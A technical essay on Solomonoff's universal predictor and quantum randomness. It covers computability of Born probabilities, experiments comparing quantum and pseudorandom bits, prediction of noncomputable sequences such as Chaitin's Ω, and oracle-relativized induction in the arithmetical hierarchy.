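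*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) similarly distinguishes random processes from random products. A process is random if nobody can predict its outcomes, and a product is random if it has no description much shorter than itself. An ideal coin is a random process even though it could land heads forever, with probability zero. Conversely, a computable sequence can look random. The Champernowne sequence, 0 1 00 01 10 11 000…, lists all binary strings in order. Every block of k bits occurs in it with a limiting frequency of 2^(−k), as in coin flips, yet a short program prints it.

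### Martin-Löf randomness

A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a measure μ if it passes every effective statistical test for μ, such as whether the frequencies of 0s and 1s approach their probabilities. Hutter uses an equivalent condition found by Levin, that there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every prefix x of the sequence.

This condition can be understood through gambling. Suppose a casino offers odds that are fair if μ is correct, and a gambler starts with one dollar and always divides their money between 0 and 1 according to M's forecasts. After the string x, the gambler has M(x)/μ(x) dollars. The sequence is random if this amount never exceeds some fixed limit. Suppose the casino treats the Champernowne sequence as coin flips, and a 1,000-bit program prints it. M gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000), so the gambler has at least 2^(n−1000)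 dollars after n bits. That is more than a thousand dollars after 1,010 bits, and this minimum doubles with every further bit.

A sequence drawn from μ is Martin-Löf random with probability 1. To see why, let c be any amount of money, and let S be the set of strings at which the gambler's money first exceeds c dollars. No string in S is the beginning of another, so their M-probabilities add up to at most 1. Each string x in S has a μ-probability below M(x)/c, so their μ-probabilities add up to less than 1/c. The chance that the gambler ever has more than 1,024 dollars is therefore less than one in 1,024.

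Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1, so it allows M's forecasts to fail to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences. Hutter shows that dominance alone cannot rule out such exceptions, because some smaller mixtures also have that property and fail to converge. One example is an equal mixture of two coins, which give 1 with probability ¼ and ¾, on the sequence 010101…. After every even number of bits, the sequence so far has the same probability under both coins, so the mixture's forecast is one half and never converges to either coin's. Yet the sequence so far is never more than twice as probable under the mixture as under either coin, so the sequence satisfies Levin's condition with the mixture in place of M. M does not keep returning to a forecast of one half on this sequence, because its hypotheses include a program that prints 010101….

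### Computing the Born probabilities

In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the squared size of its amplitude. Between measurements, the list of amplitudes changes through multiplication by a matrix, U. A measurement leaves the system in the state that corresponds to the outcome.

To find the probability μ(x) of a whole record x, one multiplies the initial list by U, sets every amplitude to zero except that of the first recorded outcome, and repeats both steps for each later outcome. The squared magnitude of the remaining amplitude is μ(x). Suppose each step rotates a quantum bit by 30 degrees and then measures it. If the bit starts as 0, the first outcome is 1 with probability sin² 30° = ¼. If the first outcome is 1, the second is also 1 with probability cos² 30° = ¾, so the record 11 has probability 3/16.

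If a program can approximate the initial amplitudes, the entries of U and the directions of measurement to any accuracy, it can do the same for μ(x), because calculating μ(x) takes only finitely many additions and multiplications. The measure is then computable, and M's forecasts converge on the Born probabilities with probability 1. This still holds if the experimenter changes the settings after each outcome, as long as the changes follow a computable rule.

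Özkural argues that the probabilities of a finite quantum system are always computable, because finitely many parameters define its wave function. But even a single parameter can be noncomputable. *Measurability and Computability* suggests that Planck's constant almost surely is. Its numerical value depended on units derived from the size of the Earth, so Ozawa treats it as an arbitrary real number, and almost all real numbers are noncomputable. Since 2019 the definition of the kilogram has made the constant's value an exact decimal, and therefore computable, but one could make the same argument about constants without units, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The argument is weak, because nobody knows whether nature's constants resemble random draws from a continuum. If one of them were noncomputable, some quantum experiments could act as coins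 with a noncomputable bias, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

### Nielsen's halting observable

Measurements are another possible source of noncomputability. An observable is a quantity that the mathematics of quantum mechanics treats as measurable. The physicist Paul Dirac claimed in an influential textbook that experimenters could in theory measure every observable. Nielsen (1997), in *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics*, showed that this claim conflicts with the physical Church–Turing thesis.

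A single mode of light can contain any whole number of photons. The mathematics allows an observable whose value is h(n) when there are n photons, where h(n) is again 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever. To solve the halting problem for program n, an experimenter would prepare n photons and measure this observable. An imperfect instrument would be enough. If it were right 90% of the time for every n, the majority result of 50 runs would be wrong less than once in a million cases.

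Nielsen also describes a version with a single spinning particle, which rotates by an angle whose binary digits encode h. He does not consider this version physically interesting, because a slight error in the angle gives wrong answers. The photon version does not have this weakness, but he suspects that all constructions with finitely many dimensions do. He concludes that either the Church–Turing thesis needs revision or nature allows only some observables and some kinds of motion, and he conjectures that the thesis is essentially correct.

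Ozawa objects that any real instrument is accurate only for a limited range of states. He calls an observable measurable if, for every finite list of states and margins of error, some instrument gives the right average values within those margins. The halting observable is measurable by this standard. For the first 1,000 values of n, the instrument is a photon counter with a table of 1,000 bits. A suitable table exists for any finite number of values, but no program can produce all these tables, so the instruments do not provide a method of computing h.

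Ozawa's definition removes the contradiction without explaining why a single instrument could not work for every n. The Born rule explains this more directly. Suppose the instrument's design and the laws it obeys are computable. Then one program can calculate the probability p(n) that the instrument shows 1. If the instrument were right at least 90% of the time, calculating p(n) to within 0.1 would reveal h(n), which no program can compute. The instrument would therefore need something noncomputable in its design or in the laws of physics. *Quantum information theory*, also by Nielsen, reaches a similar conclusion for quantum circuits, the usual model of a quantum computer. However, Nielsen points out that nobody had shown that quantum computers, whose state spaces have finitely many dimensions, can simulate every natural process.

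### Are quantum outcomes always noncomputable?

The Born rule implies that a sequence of fifty-fifty quantum outcomes is noncomputable with probability 1. Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil argued in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* that such sequences are noncomputable without exception.

Their argument uses the Kochen–Specker theorem, which concerns quantum systems with at least three distinguishable states. One can ask a three-state system yes-or-no questions in groups of three, and exactly one answer in each group is yes. Many questions belong to several groups. The theorem is that nobody can fix all the answers in advance if each question must have the same answer in all its groups.

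The original theorem does not identify which questions lack a predetermined answer. *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2012) proves a version that does. The proof considers a system prepared so that the answer to one question is certainly yes, and a second question whose direction is between about 37 and 53 degrees from that of the first. If the second question also had a predetermined yes, the answers to other questions would follow through a chain of overlapping groups until one group had three noes, which is a contradiction. A predetermined no leads to a similar contradiction. Later work extended the result to all angles at which the answer is uncertain.

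Abbott and colleagues infer that repeated measurements of this kind always produce a bi-immune sequence, which means that no program can correctly give infinitely many of its bits. They make four assumptions:

- Every measurement has a single, definite result.
- If a result is predetermined, it does not depend on which compatible measurements accompany it.
- A system prepared in some state has a predetermined yes to the question of whether it is in that state.
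- If a computable function gives all the results in an infinite series, those results were predetermined.

The last assumption turns a statement about computability into one about physics, and it is the most doubtful. If each bit is random, an endless run of 0s is possible, although its probability is zero. Such a run would be computable, but that would not show that anything had determined the bits beforehand. A sequence of coin flips is already bi-immune with probability 1, so the argument adds only that the exceptions, which have probability zero, cannot occur.

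Bi-immunity also matters little for prediction. Writing every bit of a bi-immune sequence twice gives another bi-immune sequence, because a program that computed infinitely many of the new bits would also compute infinitely many of the old ones. Yet M would soon learn that every second bit repeats the one before. What M learns from quantum measurements depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on whether the outcomes are noncomputable.

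### Comparing quantum and pseudorandom bits

No experiment can directly show that a source is noncomputable, because any finite record is computable. Researchers have instead compared quantum bits with pseudorandom bits, which a program generates from a short seed. They used both to test whether numbers are prime.

The Solovay–Strassen test checks whether a number n is prime by taking a smaller number a and checking a relation between the two that always holds if n is prime. If n is composite, the relation fails for at least half of the possible values of a, so n passes k random checks with probability at most 2^(−k). Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that the test makes no mistakes if the values of a come from a suitably long incompressible string. Long pseudorandom strings are highly compressible, so they might do worse than quantum random strings.

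An early comparison, *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010), found differences between quantum and other sources in all its tests, according to *Quantumness, Randomness and Computability* (2015). The 2018 experiment by Abbott and colleagues had less clear results. It used 80 strings of 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits from each of six generators. Five were pseudorandom, and the sixth was a superconducting circuit with three energy levels, designed to meet the conditions of the Kochen–Specker argument. Two of the four primality tests showed a difference. One difference reversed when the experimenters swapped all 0s and 1s, which suggested that it came from unequal numbers of the two. The other disappeared after the swap, although swapping bits does not affect computability.

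In *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (2021), Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer repeated the tests with 100 strings of about 1.68 billion bits from each of six generators, two quantum and four pseudorandom. They found no difference that indicated noncomputability. One quantum generator, based on pairs of photons, had produced only 6.4 million bits, so they filled each of its strings by repeating a 64,000-bit piece about 26,000 times. Two of the four tests did not detect even this repetition.

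Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023), in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, then reported an advantage for quantum bits. They took ten strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) each from an improved three-level quantum circuit, and ten each from the pseudorandom generators SHA3 and Mersenne Twister. They counted how often a composite number passed as prime. The number 9 passed an average of 536 times per quantum string, compared with 266 for SHA3 and 260 for Mersenne Twister. For 15, the averages were 132, 60 and 58. The difference between the quantum strings and each of the others had a p-value of 0.0047, just below their threshold of 0.005.

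The two groups interpret false passes in opposite ways. Kavulich and colleagues see them as a possible sign of too little randomness, because the theorem implies that incompressible strings produce none. Agüero Trejo and colleagues see a higher count as a sign of more randomness, because false passes are rare and finding them requires many different values of a.

The earlier data favour the first interpretation. Kavulich and colleagues averaged their rates over several sources, including a quantum one based on vacuum fluctuations. Those averages correspond to about 258 false passes for the number 9 and 60 for the number 15 in 2³² bits. These figures match those of the pseudorandom generators in the later experiment, so the exception is the three-level circuit rather than quantum sources in general.

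A bias toward 0s or 1s could be the cause. When n is 9, each value of a comes from a block of three bits, and a false pass requires about a dozen blocks in a row to be 000 or 111. If 57% of the bits had the same value, such runs would be about twice as common. A bias of this size is plausible because the circuit's detector misidentified its two upper energy levels in about 12% and 22% of cases. Agüero Trejo and colleagues do not report the proportions of 0s and 1s or repeat the test with the two swapped.

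### A pseudorandom program behind the outcomes

Schmidhuber thinks that quantum outcomes only look random, and that a short, fast program generates them. He suggests looking for patterns in the decay of neutrons and in measurements on distant entangled particles. He concedes that one might confirm this prediction but not necessarily refute it within any fixed time, and he thinks evidence is lacking mainly because few people have looked for it. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has also proposed a deterministic theory beneath quantum mechanics. Any theory in which all results are predetermined must reject Abbott and colleagues' second assumption, that a predetermined result does not depend on which other measurements are made with it.

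If Schmidhuber is right, M's forecasts will move away from the Born probabilities. Suppose that a 10,000-bit program prints all the outcomes of a series of fifty-fifty measurements. M's total log loss can then never exceed 10,000 bits, so it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 10,000 times, and its forecasts eventually approach certainty. A physicist using the Born rule would lose one bit per measurement. In the gambling example, the casino would be using the wrong odds, and the gambler's winnings would grow without limit.

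This would happen even if the program were extremely slow. But M is not computable, and physicists with ordinary computers might never find the program. Cryptographers design pseudorandom generators whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. Schmidhuber expects the program to be fast because he favours the Speed Prior, and a fast program would at least be quicker to test.

### Many worlds

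In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the branching universe as a whole evolves deterministically, so a program can calculate it if the law and the initial state are computable. But this does not determine what a particular observer will see. After n measurements with two possible outcomes each, there are 2ⁿ records, each with its own observers. If the measurements continue forever, every infinite sequence of outcomes occurs in some branch, including 000… and all other computable sequences. Abbott and colleagues exclude this interpretation by assuming that every measurement has a single result.

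M uses only the observer's own record, so it treats a branching universe the same as one with real chance. In a branch where the outcomes are typical of the Born rule, its forecasts converge on the Born probabilities. In a branch where every outcome so far has been 0, M becomes almost certain that the next will be 0, and it is wrong for the observers who then see a 1. The convergence theorem now bounds M's total squared error averaged over branches, with each branch weighted by its Born probability, and the bound is the same as before.

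The result depends on these weights. Suppose each measurement gives 1 with a Born probability of ¾. With Born weights, M's forecasts converge on ¾ in almost all branches. But if every branch counts equally, most records contain roughly as many 0s as 1s, and M's forecasts approach ½ in most of them. We therefore cannot use M to explain why an observer should expect Born frequencies, and supporters of many worlds have to justify the weights another way. Schmidhuber proposes different weights, under which we are more likely to find ourselves in a branch that a short, fast program can compute. In such a branch, M would eventually predict the individual outcomes.

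## How Solomonoff's predictor performs when the source is not computable

Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover a source whose probabilities no program can compute, such as a quantum experiment that depends on a noncomputable constant. His predictor, M, may still forecast such a source well, and it has a second guarantee that requires no assumption about the source.

### Reliability and optimality

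Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a predictor might be universal. A predictor is reliable if its forecasts converge on the true probabilities whenever the source is computable. It is optimal if, on every sequence, its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

M's reliability helps an observer only if physics makes the source of the observer's record computable. Its optimality is just the limit on regret that dominance implies, so it holds for every string. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) even allows an adversary to choose the string. A physicist's 5,000-bit forecasting program can never beat M by more than about 5,000 bits in total, whatever nature is like.

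Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction: we cannot show that induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does. M does not quite meet this standard. Sterkenburg notes that M's forecasts may fail to converge on a sequence even when those of some computable predictor do. The constant limits only the total loss, so M can offset an occasional bad forecast with slightly better ones at other steps.

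Physics affects how much M's optimality matters. Comparing M only with computable predictors makes sense if nobody can build any other kind, which is roughly the physical computation thesis. A forecaster with a device that violated this thesis might beat M by an unlimited amount.

### A coin with a noncomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, and no program can compute θ. The law for the tosses then has no weight in M. But *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that M still predicts the tosses well, because a simple computable predictor does.

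That predictor is Laplace's rule. After n tosses with s heads, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule comes from a Bayesian mixture that treats all biases between 0 and 1 as equally likely. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, almost all these biases are noncomputable, yet the mixture is easy to compute. It gives a string of s heads and f tails the probability s!f!/(s + f + 1)!.

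The cost of not knowing θ is small because n tosses reveal it only to within about 1/√n. Biases that close to θ predict the tosses almost as well as θ does, and they make up about 1/√n of the mixture. The mixture therefore gives the tosses roughly 1/√n of the probability that θ gives them, which is a regret of ½ log₂ n bits. Since M dominates Laplace's rule, its expected regret against someone who knows θ is at most about

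½ log₂ n + constant.

After a million tosses this is roughly 10 bits plus the constant, and after a billion it is roughly 15 bits plus the constant. If θ is close to one half, even someone who knows θ loses nearly a million bits on the first million tosses, so the extra 10 hardly matter. Under mild conditions, d unknown constants add about d/2 · log₂ n bits to the loss. A law of physics with 20 noncomputable constants would add about 200 bits, plus a constant, to M's loss over a million observations.

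M's forecasts even converge on the coin's bias θ for almost every θ. The mixture behind Laplace's rule is a computable measure, so if it generates the sequence, M's forecasts converge with probability 1 on those of Laplace's rule, which in turn converge on the bias. Sampling from the mixture amounts to picking a bias uniformly at random and then tossing the coin, so convergence can fail only on a set of biases with total length zero. This argument does not show that M's forecasts converge for any particular noncomputable θ, but the limit on M's regret still forces its average squared error towards zero.

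### The halting sequence

The sequence h(1), h(2), h(3), ..., which records which programs halt, is deterministic. A forecaster who knew it would have zero loss, so M's regret equals its total loss.

That loss is small. A program can print the first n terms if it contains n and a count of how many of the first n programs stop, just as the fraudulent oracle stores only the number 412. M's total loss is therefore at most about 2 log₂ n bits, plus a few bits to mark where the numbers end and a constant for the rest of the program. For a million terms, each number takes about 20 bits, so the two together take about 40.

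This estimate agrees with a 1968 lemma by J. Barzdins, quoted in *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008). Take any set of whole numbers whose members a program can list, such as the index numbers of the programs that stop. The set can be written as a sequence with 1 for each number in the set and 0 for each number outside it. If n is already known, describing the first n terms takes at most log₂ n bits, plus a constant. For some sets, it takes at least log₂ n bits for every n.

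A description that must include n can need twice as many bits. According to *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant are always enough, and some sets need nearly that many for infinitely many n.

M can do better than this because a program counts towards M(x) even if it prints more than x, so the program can use the next power of two instead of n. For a million terms, that is 2²⁰, and the program only has to store the exponent, 20, which takes a few bits. It also has to store how many of the first 2²⁰ programs stop, which takes at most 21 bits. M's total loss is therefore about log₂ n plus smaller terms, and doubling the length of the record adds only about one bit.

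M therefore predicts the standard example of a noncomputable sequence almost perfectly, giving the correct term a probability of one half or less at most about 30 times, plus the constant, over the first million terms.

### Chaitin's Ω

Chaitin's constant, Ω, is the probability that a universal machine halts on a random program, where programs must mark their own end. Like the halting sequence, Ω has a short definition and is fully determined once the machine is fixed. Yet M's total log loss on the binary digits of Ω is at most a constant lower than the loss from giving each digit probability 1/2.

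This is because Ω contains the same information as the halting sequence, far more compactly. Someone who knows the first 20 bits of Ω can run all programs side by side, adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts, until the total reaches the number given by those bits. Any program of up to 20 bits that has not halted by then never will, because it would add at least 2⁻²⁰ and push the total above Ω. The first 20 bits of Ω are thus enough to solve the halting problem for all programs of up to 20 bits, and there can be up to about a million of these.

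No program can compress the first k digits of Ω by more than a constant number of bits. Given those digits, one can find every program of up to k bits that stops, collect their outputs, and print a string that is not among them. This string has complexity greater than k. If the first k digits had a description much shorter than k bits, the string would too, which is a contradiction.

The digits of Ω are therefore Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. By Levin's criterion, which Hutter uses, there is a constant c such that M assigns the first n digits a probability of at most c · 2^(−n). M's total loss is then at least n − log₂ c bits. A forecaster who always assigns probability one half to each digit loses exactly n bits. M loses about a million bits on the first million digits, compared with about 30 for the same number of terms of the halting sequence. A halting oracle would make the digits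 of Ω computable.

### How quickly the cost grows

M's loss on a record of length n is at most the loss of the best computable predictor for that record, plus the length of that predictor's program and a constant. The best predictor may change with n. Laplace's rule works for a biased coin at every length, and its regret grows slowly. Predicting the halting sequence takes a program that grows by about one bit each time the record doubles in length. For Ω, the program has to grow as fast as the record.

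Knowing that a source is noncomputable therefore gives very little information about how hard it is to predict. Some noncomputable sources are intermediate in difficulty. For example, if a sequence alternates between 0s and the digits of Ω, M loses about half a bit per term.

The same noncomputable constant can add a little or a lot to M's total loss, depending on how a physical system reveals it. In the earlier example, a pointer turns by a fixed fraction of a circle at each step while an observer records which half of the dial it is in. Suppose that fraction is Ω. Two turning fractions produce different records of n steps only if they are on opposite sides of some fraction j/(2k), or if at least one of them equals such a fraction, where j and k are whole numbers and k is at most n. Any two different fractions of this form are at least 1/(4n²) apart, so a computable mixture that treats all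 turning fractions as equally likely gives the actual record a probability of at least 1/(4n²). M's total loss is therefore at most 2 log₂ n + 2 bits plus a constant, or about 42 bits plus the constant after a million steps.

If the pointer instead starts a fraction Ω of the way around the dial and that fraction doubles at each step, M's loss is about one bit per step, because each doubling reveals a new binary digit of Ω.

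### Optimality without a usable predictor

No discovery about nature could refute M's optimality, so it looks like the better defence of universal induction. However, M is not computable, unlike the predictors with which the theorem compares it. Putnam's argument also shows that no computable predictor is optimal, because an optimal one would have only a bounded total loss on the computable sequence built to defeat it.

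Enlarging the pool of permitted predictors to all those whose forecasts a program can approximate from below would still leave out M. That is the natural larger pool to try, because a program can approximate M(x) from below. But Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate M's forecasts, M(1|x), in this way.

Suppose they did. One could then search for a number of 1s after which M's forecast of another 1 is above one half, write down that many 1s, and add a 0. The search must succeed, because M learns the sequence that continues with 1s forever. Repeating this procedure produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which M gives a probability below one half, and this contradicts M's reliability on computable sequences.

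M's forecasts are only limit computable, so anyone approximating them with a program has to stop it at some point and use its current output as the forecast. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, the forecaster is relying on something noncomputable. Expanding the pool to include all limit-computable predictors does not help either, because a version of Putnam's argument with a halting oracle shows that none of them is optimal for that pool.

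### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this difficulty also undermines the usual answer to the objection that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders answer that the choice does not matter in the long run, because the versions of M for different machines dominate one another and so their forecasts converge with probability 1. When critics object that M is not computable, defenders answer that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these two answers conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

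By Putnam's argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations to Solomonoff's predictor may give probability zero to different sequences, so one can learn to predict a sequence that the other has ruled out. As a simplified example, suppose one forecaster always predicts a fair coin, while another gives equal initial weight to a fair coin and to a source that produces only 0s. After ten 0s, the second forecaster gives another 0 a probability of 99.95%, while the first still gives it 50%, and their predictions will never converge if the 0s continue forever.

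Real approximations to M would recognize a run of 0s, but the same thing can happen with more complicated sequences. Neth cites a theorem that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018. If one forecaster gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two of them polarizing. Two forecasters polarize if their disagreement approaches the maximum possible as they see more of the same evidence.

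Accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero would rule out some computable sequences in advance. This would be an assumption about the world beyond computability, which Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid.

A defender might also say that M gives an agent's real probabilities, and that the approximations are just tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that anyone's real probabilities can be noncomputable, because it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only computable ones. That is a claim about physics, close to the physical computation thesis. If it is true, long-run agreement between versions of M does not help people who have to choose between approximations.

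### M as a standard

Defenders of M can accept all this and reply that M is a standard for judging predictors, not a procedure for making predictions. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that M could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Hutter regards the Speed Prior and ordinary data compressors as rough approximations to it. Ebtekar and colleagues, who mention Neth and Sterkenburg among the critics, agree that M is not a practical algorithm and describe it as the formal optimum for a learner with unlimited computing power.

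Ebtekar and colleagues support this view with a tighter limit on M's regret. They prove that a predictor's advantage over M is at most the information its program contains about the data, plus a constant. A program that contains next year's sports results can beat M at predicting them, but adding a million unrelated random bits to a program gives it no such advantage. They also give M access to a store of background information, so a predictor gains no advantage over M from knowledge already in the store.

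Sterkenburg doubts that such a standard offers much guidance. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation to M. The advice to approximate M therefore excludes no computable predictor unless there is a further reason to prefer a particular machine. Also, no such approximation is reliable for all computable sources, as M is, and that reliability was the reason for choosing M as the standard. This seems a strong objection to using M to guide the design of predictors, but it does not affect the theorem about regret.

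The gap between M and usable predictors also depends on the source. For a coin with a noncomputable bias, Laplace's rule achieves a regret of about ½ log₂ n. For the digits of Ω, always forecasting one half is as good as M, up to a constant. But *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* describes a set whose members a program can list, but whose membership, recorded as a sequence of 1s and 0s, resists compression by every method with a computable time limit. Any computable predictor's total loss on this sequence grows in proportion to n, while M's grows only like log₂ n. If a physical process produced such a sequence, M would predict it almost perfectly, but no computable approximation would do nearly as well.

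## Induction with a halting oracle and the levels above it

Solomonoff's predictor, M, loses about one bit per digit on Ω because no program can compute those digits. A program with a halting oracle could compute them, so we can build a stronger predictor by relativizing M. Relativizing a definition or proof means repeating it with every machine given access to the same oracle.

### The relativized mixture

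Let A be any infinite sequence of bits, and give every monotone machine an extra read-only tape that contains A. M^A(x) is the probability that a universal machine with this tape, running on coin flips, prints a string beginning with x. As with M, this agrees up to a constant factor with a weighted sum,

M^A(x) = Σ 2^(−K^A(ν)) ν(x),

which now covers every semimeasure ν that a program with access to A can approximate from below. K^A is the length of the shortest program when programs may read A.

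The construction still works because the machines can be listed by their rule tables, which do not depend on the contents of the extra tape. M^A therefore dominates every member of its class. The other two steps of the convergence proof hold for any source, so the theorem holds for M^A. If a program with access to A can compute the measure μ, the total expected squared error of M^A is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K^A(μ), plus a constant.

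M^A also dominates M, because some machines ignore the extra tape. So whatever A contains, M^A loses at most a constant number of bits more than M on any sequence.

Now let A be the sequence h, which records which programs halt. Some program runs all programs in parallel and halts once the total probability of those that have halted exceeds ½. Its entry in h shows whether Ω is above ½. Comparing Ω with ¼ or ¾ in the same way gives the next binary digit, and so on. A single program with access to h can therefore print all the digits, so the total loss of M^h on Ω is at most that program's length plus a constant.

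Suppose the program has 500 bits. Ignoring the constant, M^h assigns the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most 500 times, whereas M loses about a million bits on the first million digits. With the oracle added, Hutter's bound for deterministic sequences also limits the sum of M^h's squared errors to 500 · (ln 2)/2, or about 173.

For a coin that lands heads with probability Ω, the oracle reduces the regret from about ½ log₂ n bits to a constant. It does not help with fair coin flips, since M already learns their probabilities. It may also help little with a coin whose bias no program can compute even with h.

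An oracle can also shorten descriptions of things that are computable without it. One example is the longest time that any program of up to 1,000 bits runs before stopping. This is a whole number, so some program prints it, but the shortest such program needs about 1,000 bits. With h, a fixed set of instructions and the number 1,000 are enough. M^h can therefore learn some computable sources much faster than M.

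### The arithmetical hierarchy

Machines with access to h have their own halting problem, which h does not solve. The proof is the same as for ordinary machines. Let h′ be the sequence that records which programs with access to h stop. Machines with access to h′ have a halting problem that h′ does not solve, and so on without end.

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies sets of whole numbers by the form of the condition for membership. A set is Σ₁ if n belongs to it exactly when "there is a k such that S(n, k)", where a program can check whether S(n, k) holds. The programs that stop form a Σ₁ set, because program n stops exactly when there is a k such that it has stopped after k steps. A Π₁ condition starts with "for every k" instead.

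Each higher level adds one more alternation. The programs that print infinitely many bits form a Π₂ set, because for every number of bits there is a number of steps after which the program has printed that many. A Σ₂ condition starts with "there is" and continues with "for every". Sets that are both Σₙ and Πₙ are Δₙ, and a program can decide membership in exactly the Δ₁ sets. By Post's theorem, a program with h can list the members of exactly the Σ₂ sets and decide membership in exactly the Δ₂ sets.

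A function f's place in the hierarchy depends on the set of pairs (x, q), with x a string and q a rational number, for which f(x) > q. The function is lower semicomputable if this set is Σ₁ and limit computable if it is Δ₂.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, used this method to place M and three variants in the arithmetical hierarchy. Two of the variants correct M's loss of probability as strings grow. Normalized M rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every step so that they sum to 1, which preserves their ratio and M's dominance. The measure mixture removes the contributions of programs that print only finitely many bits. Its total is still below 1, so the third variant normalizes it by multiplying everything by a constant.

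| Predictor | Probability of a string | Forecast given the past |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁, not Δ₁ | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| Normalized M | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| Measure mixture | Π₂, not Δ₂ | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |
| Normalized measure mixture | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ | Δ₃, neither Σ₂ nor Π₂ |

Removing the programs that stall makes the predictor harder to compute, because computing it then requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter prove this for a specially built universal machine. They take a Π₂ set that is not Δ₂ and give the machine, for each number n, a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then prints zeros forever if n is in the set and stalls otherwise. The machine's other programs come in pairs that print the same output with 0s and 1s swapped.

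For n = 3, the measure mixture therefore gives 11110 and 00001 equal probabilities if 3 is not in the set, and probabilities that differ by 1/32 if 3 is in the set. If a program's guesses settled on these probabilities for every n, they would also settle on which numbers are in the set, which is impossible for a set that is not Δ₂. The lower limits in the last two rows of the table hold for specific machines like this one.

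Relativizing M to the halting oracle moves it up one level in the arithmetical hierarchy. M^h(x) is Σ₂ but not Δ₂, so an ordinary computer cannot produce guesses that converge to it, although it can for M(x).

### Which classes contain a dominating predictor

Every countable class of semimeasures has a mixture that dominates it, but the mixture may be harder to compute than its members. Hutter compared seven classes to find out when this happens. Four are classes of semimeasures: those whose values a program can calculate exactly as fractions, those computable to any accuracy, the lower semicomputable ones and the limit computable ones. The other three are the corresponding classes of measures, of which there are only three because every lower semicomputable measure is also computable.

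Every lower semicomputable measure is computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so each string's probability has a falling upper bound given by the rising lower bounds on the others. A semimeasure can be lower semicomputable without being computable because its probabilities can add up to less than 1.

For each of the 49 ordered pairs of classes, Hutter asks whether one contains a predictor that dominates every member of the other. Four results settle all the cases:

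- Some lower semicomputable semimeasure, namely M, dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures.
- Some limit-computable measure, namely normalized M, dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures.
- No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.
- No limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

Of the seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are therefore the largest that a limit-computable predictor can dominate. This is the best argument for giving M special status.

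The result about computable semimeasures follows from Putnam's argument. For example, if a computable predictor assigns each bit of the sequence built to defeat it a probability of at most 0.6, it assigns the first 100 bits together a probability of at most 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²³, and this bound approaches zero as more bits are added. The measure that puts all its probability on this sequence is computable and assigns the same bits a probability of 1, so no fixed fraction can satisfy the definition of dominance.

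To extend this to limit-computable semimeasures, Hutter uses the fact that a function is limit computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any accuracy. In one direction, suppose an ordinary program's guesses converge to f(x). A program with h can search for a fraction y and a time m such that every guess after m is within ε of y. To test each pair, it can write a second program that stops if it finds a later guess outside that range, then use h to check whether the second program ever stops. The search eventually finds a suitable pair, and y is then at most ε from f(x).

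In the other direction, suppose a program computes f(x) to a given accuracy using h. It reads only finitely many entries of h before it answers. An ordinary program can replace h by a list of the programs that have stopped within t steps, and let t grow. Eventually all the entries read are correct, and the answer no longer changes.

The argument about computable predictors still works if every machine has access to h. A predictor is computable with h exactly when it is limit computable, so the same argument proves the result about limit-computable predictors.

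The same argument works at every level. The sequence that Putnam's method builds to defeat M is computable with h. M loses about a bit or more per step on it, while the total loss of M^h stays below a constant. But the sequence that defeats M^h in the same way is computable with h′, so only the predictor with h′ learns it, and a sequence computable one level up defeats that predictor too. An oracle that covered every finite level would not end this regress, because machines with access to it would still have a halting problem. Reflective oracles, which may answer some questions at random, avoid the regress.

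### Machines that revise their output

Schmidhuber found intermediate levels by changing the rules for output instead of adding an oracle. A monotone machine can never erase a bit, so it would have to determine each digit of Ω before printing it. His general Turing machines can change earlier bits. A program on such a machine describes a sequence if it revises each bit only finitely many times, even if nobody can tell when the last revision has been made.

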